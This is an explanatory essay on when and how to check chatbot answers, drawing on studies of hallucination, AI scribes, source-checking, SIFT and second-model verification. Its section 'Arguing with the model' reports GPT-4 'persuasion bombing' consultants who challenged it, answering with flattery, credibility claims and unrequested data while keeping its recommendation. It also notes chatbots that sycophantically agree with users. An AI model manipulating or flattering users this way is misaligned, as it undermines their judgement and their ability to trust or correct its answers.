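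*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if employers base pay only on the accuracy of the finished work, the cost of keeping people attentive when they check an AI's work grows without limit as the AI improves. A check that catches 90% of errors raises the chance of a correct result by 9 percentage points when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, but by only 1.8 points when it is wrong 2% of the time, so a bonus for correct results would have to be five times as large to make the same check worth the worker's effort.

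The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct the AI's errors when doing so took extra work.

### How much error a task can absorb

Some tasks tolerate errors better than others, and programming tolerates invented functions very well. These errors, which Willison calls the least dangerous mistakes, almost never go unnoticed and do little harm, because the program fails when it tries to call the function.

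Code can run without crashing and still be wrong, as when a payroll program applies last year's tax rate. Willison argues that neither careful review nor automated tests can prove that code is right, so programmers have to try it themselves. Almost every time he assumed that a rarely used part of a program worked, he later regretted it. Yet *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that experienced developers who supervise coding agents tend to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

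An error in a clinical note doesn't cause a visible failure, as a bug can when it crashes a program. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (2026), 47 first-year medical students at Yale wrote notes on a simulated consultation, then revised them using an AI's note based on a recording of the same consultation. The marking scheme required the section on the main complaint to state how long the patient had had the symptoms, but only 8 of the 47 AI notes did so there.

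The students' notes stayed about as good as before in nine of the ten parts that raters scored. In the tenth, the main complaint, fully acceptable notes fell from 21 to 16 and unacceptable ones rose from 3 to 7. This is weak evidence of harm, because the result was on the border of statistical significance and was one of ten comparisons. Of the 47 students, 26 agreed that the AI's note left out important details.

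An omission doesn't count as hallucination, because the note states nothing false, but it is just as hard to spot as a plausible false statement, since the note reads well without the missing detail. These students were better able to notice omissions than most users because they had interviewed the patient and written their own note before seeing the AI's, whereas in hospitals the AI's note usually comes first.

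Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports on a pilot at NYU Langone Health in New York that covered 100 hospital admissions. Junior doctors edited AI-written summaries less than summaries written by physicians, and the senior doctors who reviewed the summaries found more inaccuracies in those that had started as AI drafts. The junior doctors had missed these errors, but the senior doctors caught them, so the pilot doesn't show that patients came to harm.

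Health advice can be dangerous even when every sentence in it is reasonable. Patient Care Online (2026) describes an AI-drafted reply to a 32-year-old woman with persistent nausea who took medication for acid reflux. The draft suggested changing her diet, while her physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A patient who received only the draft would have had no sign that an important question was missing.

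Searching for rare events requires a very low error rate. Kucharski's *Small hallucinations, big problems* gives the example of a model that scans reports for such events. Suppose 10 of 100,000 reports describe a real event, and the model finds all 10 but also invents an event in 0.1% of the others. It raises about 110 alarms, of which about 100 are false. An error rate of only one in a thousand therefore makes more than 90% of the alarms false, and someone has to check every alarm.

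### When a check is worth making

A check is worth making when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than what it costs:

error rate × cost of an error × chance that the check catches it > cost of the check

Suppose a model is wrong 2% of the time, and a check takes one minute and catches 90% of errors. If an undetected error would waste 500 minutes, the check saves 0.02 × 500 × 0.9 = 9 minutes on average, so it is well worth doing. If the error would waste only 5 minutes, the check saves 0.09 minutes on average, and the user is better off accepting the risk. The check breaks even when an error would waste about 56 minutes.

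The next table shows the average loss the same check prevents at different error rates. The check is worth making wherever this loss is above 1.

| Cost of an error | 10% error rate | 2% error rate | 0.2% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 45 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.009 |

As models improve, users can sensibly skip more checks, but a more accurate model can still need checking if its errors are expensive enough. If an error costs 500, checking is worthwhile until the error rate falls below about 0.22%, or one wrong answer in 450.

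Users can't easily tell when a model has reached that level. Lijo applies a standard statistical rule: to be 95% confident that the error rate is below some threshold, a user has to check about 3 divided by that threshold answers and find no errors. For a threshold of 0.22%, that means roughly 1,350 correct answers in a row on the same kind of task. Few individuals will check that many, so when errors would be serious, it is usually safer to keep checking.

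A count of the harm from an error should include harm to other people, which someone in a hurry can easily ignore. Willison describes a trial judge who signed an order that relied on invented cases. An appeal court stopped the order, but the losing party first had to appeal. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for an Australian government report that cost 440,000 Australian dollars and contained errors after the firm used generative AI. A refund or a court sanction makes whoever skipped the check bear some of the loss, which gives them more reason to check next time.

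### Whether checking uses up the time saved

deBoer's objection that checking uses up much of what AI saves is partly right for long professional tasks. Lijo reanalyses GDPval, OpenAI's test of such tasks, on which experts took 404 minutes on average by hand. GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, but reviewing it took an expert 109. Even if every draft were perfect, an expert who reviewed them all would work at most 404/113.5, or about 3.6, times as fast.

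If the expert also had to redo the 61% of drafts that weren't better than their own, the work would go only 1.12 times as fast. OpenAI's announcement said that models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure leaves out the time spent on review. GPT-5 is now an old model, and a newer one's drafts would need less redoing. But no model could make the work go more than about 3.7 times as fast unless reviewing became faster.

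Skipping the review saves time at first, but correcting the errors later can take longer than the time saved. In one experiment that Lijo reanalyses, consultants worked on a task that the researchers chose because GPT-4 handled it badly. Without AI, they took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. With GPT-4 and some training in using it, they took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes each but made 24.5 more errors per 100 answers. Dividing 11.5 by 0.245 gives 47, so using GPT-4 was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than 47 minutes to correct.

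The objection is therefore strongest for tasks in which errors do serious harm and checking takes almost as long as the work, because a model may then save no time. Most checks aren't worth making when errors do little harm, and a quick check, such as following a link to the right paragraph, uses up little of the time saved.

### How AI compares with people and web search

People also make mistakes without AI, so the fair measure of harm is how many more errors reach the finished work when they use it. This number can be negative if the model prevents more errors than it adds. Lijo cites an experiment on writing tasks in which people using AI took 40% less time and received 18% higher grades.

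People currently seem to write better clinical notes than AI tools do. HealthDay (2026) reports a study in which 30 raters compared notes by 11 AI tools and 18 human note takers on five standardised cases, and gave the AI notes lower scores. The AI notes were especially poor on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Standardised cases may overstate the quality of human notes, though, since doctors often write their real notes in a hurry.

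Web search is a closer comparison for everyday questions. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which people were about as accurate on average with a language model as with web search. But when people researched products with a language model, they tended to accept its first answer, even on difficult tasks where accuracy was low. In another experiment, people with access to AI checked facts significantly less when answering medical questions.

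Reviewers may also treat an AI's mistakes more leniently than a person's. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI had given it. If other reviewers do the same, a model will do more harm than a person who makes the same number of errors, because more of the model's errors will go uncorrected.

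## Which checking habits work

Checks catch the most errors when they use information the chatbot didn't supply, such as the original source, other people's reporting or the result of running the code. Asking the same chatbot to confirm its answer catches far fewer. Much of the evidence for this comes from automatic checkers, because few experiments have compared checking habits in ordinary users.

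### Opening the source

The most useful habit is to open the original source and find the passage that is supposed to support the claim. This exposes both invented sources and real ones that don't contain what the chatbot attributes to them.

In April 2026 the researcher Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a paper. Claude replied that the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. As Illingworth recounts in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (2026), he knew this was false because he had written the paper. Any other reader could have found out in four steps:

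1. Look up the paper. It exists: Illingworth and Kirsten Jack published *Rhyme and reason* in the journal *Climate Risk Management*. The year was 2018, though, while Claude gave 2019.
2. Search the text for the figure. "27%" doesn't appear anywhere.
3. Read what the researchers did, in case Claude had only reworded a result. They ran poetry workshops with community groups in Manchester and Bristol, then analysed the poems to learn what people knew and thought about environmental change. They didn't study memory.
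4. Reach a verdict. The paper is real but the finding isn't in it, so the reader shouldn't repeat the claim. Poetry may still help memory, but anyone who wants to say so needs another source.

A reader who stopped after the first step would have found no error worse than a wrong year. The invented figure of 27% also makes the claim more persuasive, because such an exact number looks measured. Illingworth estimates that opening a source and checking a figure takes about two minutes, and reading around it perhaps ten.

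Illingworth says chatbots have almost stopped giving him invented references, and that the usual problem now is overclaiming. A summary of a real paper may present a correlation as a cause. He cites a 2025 study of 4,900 summaries by ten models, most of which generalised more broadly than the original texts. On 100 medical articles, summaries by three of the models were nearly five times as likely as experts' summaries to contain broad generalisations. To catch an overclaim, the reader has to check whether the source supports a claim as strong as the chatbot's, because the right keywords can appear in the source even when the chatbot has overstated it.

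Illingworth prompts the chatbot to give a title, author, year, link and exact supporting sentence for every factual statement, and to mark anything it can't source as unverified. This makes checking quicker, but he warns that a chatbot can invent the quoted sentence too, so the user still has to find it in the source.

Users can also prevent errors by giving the model the source before it answers. Hu and colleagues tested this with pairs of similar scientists. When the prompt contained only the two names, the models chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37% of cases, depending on the model and its settings. When the prompt also included both scientists' profiles, the highest error rate was 3.4%, and six of the eight combinations of model and setting made no errors. Those profiles were short and contained the deciding fact. A model has more chances to make mistakes with a long document, as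 when ChatGPT invented testimony for the New Mexico lawyer despite having the transcript.

Links don't help users who never open them. *The Decision to Verify* reports an experiment in which 199 people saw a chatbot's answers while working on six difficult questions, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. The chatbot always gave links, but these made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages that people opened. Unopened links may even do harm. *Just Checking* (2025) reports Li and Aral's finding that people trust an AI's answer more when it includes citations and links, even if these are wrong or invented.

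### Looking for independent coverage

A claim can match its source and still be false. In December 2024, Willison searched Google for "encanto 2" and got an AI summary of a sequel to the Disney film *Encanto*, with directors, a plot and a release date. No such film existed, and the summary linked to a page on Idea Wiki, where fans post ideas for films they would like to see. A reader who only compared the summary with the page would have found that they matched.

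SIFT, a method devised by the digital literacy teacher Mike Caulfield, deals with this kind of error. Caulfield (2019), in *SIFT (The Four Moves)*, describes the steps:

- Stop, and ask whether you know the source and its reputation.
- Investigate the source. A minute spent learning who publishes a page will often show whether it is worth reading.
- Find better coverage. If the Save the Koalas Foundation announces that koalas are extinct, look for the best source on the subject, or scan several to see what experts generally think.
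- Trace claims, quotations and images back to their original context, to see whether the version that reached you is accurate.

The second step would have exposed the *Encanto* page at once. The third helps when a chatbot gives no source, or gives one the reader can't judge. The fourth is the check used in the poetry example.

Caulfield is now revising the method. When he devised it, people mostly came across claims through links to websites they could evaluate. He argues in *A SIFT Rebuild (in progress)* that claims now mostly arrive through influencers who repackage other people's reporting without linking to it. Investigating these influencers does little to check a claim, because they only pass it on. In his draft for the AI era, he advises people to put the claim into a chatbot straight away, ask about the evidence, request better sources and then click through to see whether the chatbot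 has represented them accurately. Caulfield hasn't tested the draft and says he lacks the resources to do so.

Searching the web doesn't guarantee a better answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, the chatbot's initial answer was right on three questions and wrong on three, and people could open a Google search with one click. The number of ordinary web pages they visited had no clear relation to whether they answered correctly, either when the chatbot was right or when it was wrong.

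The questions were unusually hard to check by searching, because the researchers had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading results on the web. One question was which non-primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, but the chatbot answered Asian elephants, and someone who searched could easily find pages that seemed to confirm this. People also decided for themselves how much to search, and those who struggled most may have opened the most pages. For both reasons, the experiment doesn't show that searching is useless, but it does show that several pages with the same answer may all be wrong. Other pages are a good check only if their writers had some basis for the claim other than the page that misled the chatbot.

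### Asking for the evidence on both sides

Caulfield also recommends a follow-up he calls a "sorting prompt", which asks the chatbot for the evidence for and against a claim. Willison (2025), in *Is the LLM response wrong*, describes one of Caulfield's examples, a photo supposedly of a woman named Shirley Slade. Google's AI Mode, a chatbot with web search, usually identified the photo correctly but sometimes repeated common misinformation about it. Caulfield asked for the evidence for and against the photo being real. The reply began by calling the evidence on both sides compelling, then went through it and concluded that the photo was fake.

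This catches errors that occur when the chatbot stops searching too soon. Caulfield gives a longer example in *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*. He had seen a post accusing Bowlero, a company that owns bowling alleys, of driving out bowling leagues. He pasted the post into AI Mode, and the first answer mostly repeated the post's claim. When he asked for the evidence for and against, the next answer included the company's side. According to that answer, one busy Saturday of casual bowling could bring in about $60,000, compared with about $50,000 from a league over a whole year.

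In the same example, many of the citations were to Reddit, and Caulfield says he would trace the $60,000 figure before relying on it. A sorting prompt can miss an invented figure, which can appear on either side of a balanced answer. If the chatbot answers the follow-up without searching, it may add no new evidence.

The request for evidence should also be worded neutrally, because a question that hints at the expected answer may produce that answer. It should come after the post being checked. When Caulfield asked for the evidence without first pasting in the post, AI Mode's reply seemed meant for someone deciding where to go bowling.

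Caulfield ran more than a thousand tests and found that almost any neutral follow-up improved AI Mode's answers on average. This is encouraging, but he used an automatic grader he built himself, and he gives no error rates. He did some of this work with Google, which funded it. He told a reader that he can't easily test the method in the same way on open-ended questions, the kind most people ask a chatbot.

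### Asking the same model again

Asking the question again, or asking "Are you sure?", takes only seconds. Hu and colleagues offer a good comparison of this habit with opening a source. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, questions about scientists and used automatic detectors to look for errors in its answers.

Each detector gave every answer a suspicion score. The researchers measured the detectors' performance by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. Three of the detectors looked for disagreement or uncertainty across repeated answers. Another used two ways of comparing the answer with the scientists' full profiles.

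| Detector | AUROC, all questions | AUROC, questions where the model knew the relevant facts |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers: semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Repeated answers: SeSE | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Repeated answers: SelfCheckGPT | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Reference text: one-sided comparison | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Reference text: comparison of both candidates | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The detectors that used repeated answers barely beat chance. Given one right and one wrong answer, the best of them would identify the wrong one less than 60% of the time. The model's errors were often confident, so it tended to repeat them. A detector that compared both answers with the profiles almost always identified the wrong one.

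Hu and colleagues warn that this comparison favours the reference text, because the profiles contained the information needed to settle the question. A user has to find the right source first. The results also concern one small model and one kind of question, and a person reading a profile might do better or worse than the software. Still, the gap is so wide that a minute spent on a good source probably helps more than repeating the question several times.

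Asking the same question again is useful mainly when the answer changes, because that suggests at least one of the answers was a guess. Getting the same answer again is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

Asking "Are you sure?" works less well than asking the original question again, because it hints that the answer is wrong. Caulfield concluded that it was a bad follow-up after what he calls a very minimal test. The company TELUS Digital ran a larger test, with 200 maths and reasoning questions and four models. eCommerceNews reports that Gemini 3 Pro largely kept its correct answers when asked "Are you sure?", but the question catches errors only if the model also changes its wrong answers.

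Asking for a confidence level has a similar weakness, because models are often confident in their wrong answers.

### Asking a second model

A second model may have information that the first lacks, or may find a different source. But it also makes its own mistakes, including objections to true claims.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) tested using one model to check another's answers. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, then split each answer into separate claims and compared them with passages retrieved from the guidelines. When the smaller model rejected a claim, GPT-5.4 rewrote it, for up to three rounds. The researchers ran all the questions three times with each of four retrieval methods, which gave 1,920 final answers.

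They then went through all 606 objections that the checker had raised in the first round, and a doctor confirmed the ones they classed as hallucinations:

| What the checker had objected to | Objections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A real hallucination | 284 | 47% |
| A claim that agreed with the guidelines | 235 | 39% |
| A claim that another source supported | 50 | 8% |
| A claim from a different version of a guideline | 37 | 6% |

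Depending on the retrieval method, between 45% and 51% of the objections concerned real hallucinations. So a user who accepted every objection would have changed a sound claim about as often as a false one. (Some of the claims from other guideline versions may have been out of date, which would also matter to a doctor.)

The checker sometimes rejected a true claim, and GPT-5.4 replaced it with a false one. After the rewriting, the checker still flagged 76 claims, of which 49 were wrong. The corrections had introduced 17 of those 49 errors, or 35%.

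Even so, the whole process removed many errors. Masimov and colleagues report that only 32 of the 1,920 final answers, or 1.7%, contained a genuine error. That figure understates the errors left, because it counts only those the checker was still flagging. A doctor who reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts found five errors. Allowing for how the researchers chose the sample, about 3% of the 14,274 accepted claims, or around 450, were probably wrong. One of the errors was a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute, when the guideline specified 170.

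A single run of the check caught 36–41% of the hallucinations that the researchers had confirmed, while three runs together caught 71–80%. This is consistent with the poor results for repeated answers, because each run compared the claims with the guidelines again. More runs also produce more false alarms.

GPT-5.4 then judged the same claims from the same passages. It agreed with the smaller model on 74% of the decisions and repeated 113 of its 235 wrongful rejections. GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, so it wasn't a fully independent judge. Still, claims that the smaller model accepted were wrong more often when GPT-5.4 disputed them (3 of 11) than when it accepted them too (2 of 89). These numbers are small, but they suggest using a second model to choose which claims to look up, and relying on the source to decide whether those claims are correct.

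In *The Decision to Verify*, people who consulted more AI sources, such as another chatbot or Google's AI summaries, were more accurate overall. The benefit was clear when the first chatbot was right, but checking more AI sources had no clear effect when it was wrong. This suggests that a second AI mostly reassured people about correct answers. When the first chatbot was wrong, the second AI had probably found the same misleading pages in some cases.

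### Arguing with the model

People who suspect an error often tell the chatbot that it is wrong. A study of management consultants at Boston Consulting Group found that this can lead the chatbot to defend its answer more persuasively instead of improving it. The consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* reports that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts and examined how GPT-4 replied when 72 consultants questioned its recommendations.

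GPT-4's replies escalated in a pattern the researchers call "persuasion bombing". It first defended its recommendation with more statistics. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort and openness, but kept the recommendation. After further challenges, it combined claims about its credibility with more arguments and friendlier language. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output* adds that the model gave users large amounts of data and analysis they hadn't requested, which could lead them to override their own expert judgement.

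*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that the study included 244 consultants, 72 of whom apparently tried to validate GPT-4's output. The study is good evidence of how GPT-4 responded when challenged, but weaker evidence of how those responses affected the consultants, because it didn't randomly assign some to argue with GPT-4 and others to check its output elsewhere. GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer ones may respond differently.

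A chatbot that gives in easily is no better. Axios describes the familiar reply in which a chatbot says the user is exactly right and then makes another error. A chatbot that changes its answer whenever someone objects will change right answers too, so the user can't tell from its agreement which answer was right.

Walsh's article recommends checking facts outside the chat and asking for neutral, academic replies instead of confident ones. It also suggests that companies use separate AI systems to criticise a model's output. The cardiology study shows that someone would still have to sort the real errors from the false alarms.

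### Running, recomputing and testing

Running code exposes invented functions, but to catch a wrong result, the user needs a correct one from another source. For a payroll program, that could be last month's payslip for one employee. If the same model writes the program and the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both, and the tests will pass.

Users can often check the numbers in ordinary answers in a similar way. Suppose a chatbot says that a subscription has gone up from £8 to £10, a rise of 20%. The increase is £2, which is 25% of £8, so the percentage is wrong. A user can spot this error in seconds without knowing anything about the subscription, and can use a spreadsheet to check longer calculations.

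Recomputing checks only the steps from the inputs to the result. If the old price was really £9, the corrected figure of 25% is wrong too, and only a record of the old price will reveal the error. Recomputing also doesn't help with claims that involve no calculation, such as who wrote a book.

### Warnings, buttons and lessons

These habits take effort, so researchers have tested ways to encourage them. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar ran a preregistered experiment with 477 people, who thought they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each person sent the assistant one prompt from a list and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. McVerry (2026) describes the experiment for Penn State University in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*.

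When researchers varied how conversational the assistant was, people found the false information more credible in the highly conversational style. Liao and Sundar explain this by the "negative machine heuristic", their term for people's tendency to assume that machines lack intuition and can't make subjective judgements. A chatty assistant weakened that assumption, and people trusted it more.

They also varied what people could do about the answer. One group had no way to verify it, and another saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A third group could click a button to see whether evidence backed the answer, while a fourth had to click the button before continuing. The icon alone didn't make people more sceptical. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and nearly half of those who had the choice did so.

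This is a good reason for developers to build checks into their products, since a warning people only have to look at seems to do little. But the assistant gave everyone false information, so the experiment can't show whether the buttons would also have made people doubt true answers. Some of the people who chose to click may have been more suspicious from the start, though that is less of a problem for those who had to click.

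*The Decision to Verify* found that people were more likely to agree with a wrong answer when the chatbot was warm, with emojis and praise for the question, than when it was neutral. But their accuracy wasn't clearly lower, and politeness had the opposite effect in the quiz by Pak and colleagues.

*The Decision to Verify* also shows what excess doubt can cost. After each question, people rated how hard they thought it was for the chatbot. When the chatbot was wrong, an increase of one standard deviation in that rating went with about two and a half times the odds of a correct answer. When the chatbot was right, the same increase went with a drop of nearly 80% in the odds. People who distrusted the chatbot did well when it was wrong and badly when it was right, because they often couldn't tell which was which. (They gave the rating after answering, so some may have called a question hard because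 they had already rejected the chatbot's answer.)

General warnings didn't reliably help the people sorting shapes or the students using ChatGPT. Showing people how to check is more promising. Caulfield says the best SIFT courses he has seen involved about seven hours of teaching and a lot of practice, and that two 45-minute sessions had good but weaker effects. He is scathing about experiments that look for improvement after showing people a SIFT graphic for a couple of minutes. He is judging his own method, and those courses taught people to check things they found on the web, not chatbot answers. But his explanation is plausible. He says people are fairly good at judging a source once they know something about it, but lack practice in looking up that information.

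### A routine ordered by stakes

Checking everything this thoroughly would waste a lot of time, so the effort should depend on how much damage an error could do:

1. If an error would do no real harm, as with an actor's age, use the answer without checking.
2. If the answer will affect a small decision that is easy to reverse, ask for the evidence for and against, then open the best source.
3. If other people will rely on the answer, open the source of every important claim and find the supporting passage. Recompute the figures, and run any code on a case with a known result.
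4. If an error could damage someone's health, legal position or savings, look for independent coverage as well, and ask a qualified person, who may notice what the answer leaves out.

At any level, if a second model objects or the answer changes when asked again, go to the source before correcting anything.

Users may fairly object that catching errors is the AI company's job. In June 2026 Willison quoted Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on a German ruling that Google was liable for errors in its AI summaries. They argue that a company would be liable for inaccurate summaries written by people it hired, and that letting it blame faulty AI would give it a reason to replace those people with AI. Sundar wants AI companies to build more verification tools, and Caulfield wants them to encourage people to look further into the evidence instead of arguing with the chatbot. A company can also fix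 an error once, which is far more efficient than thousands of users catching it separately.

The objection is right about who should bear the responsibility, but today's answers still aren't safe to use without checking. Courts can award compensation only after an error has caused harm, and many people who act on a false answer will never sue. Also, only the user, not the maker, knows whether a figure will settle an argument between friends or go into a grant application.
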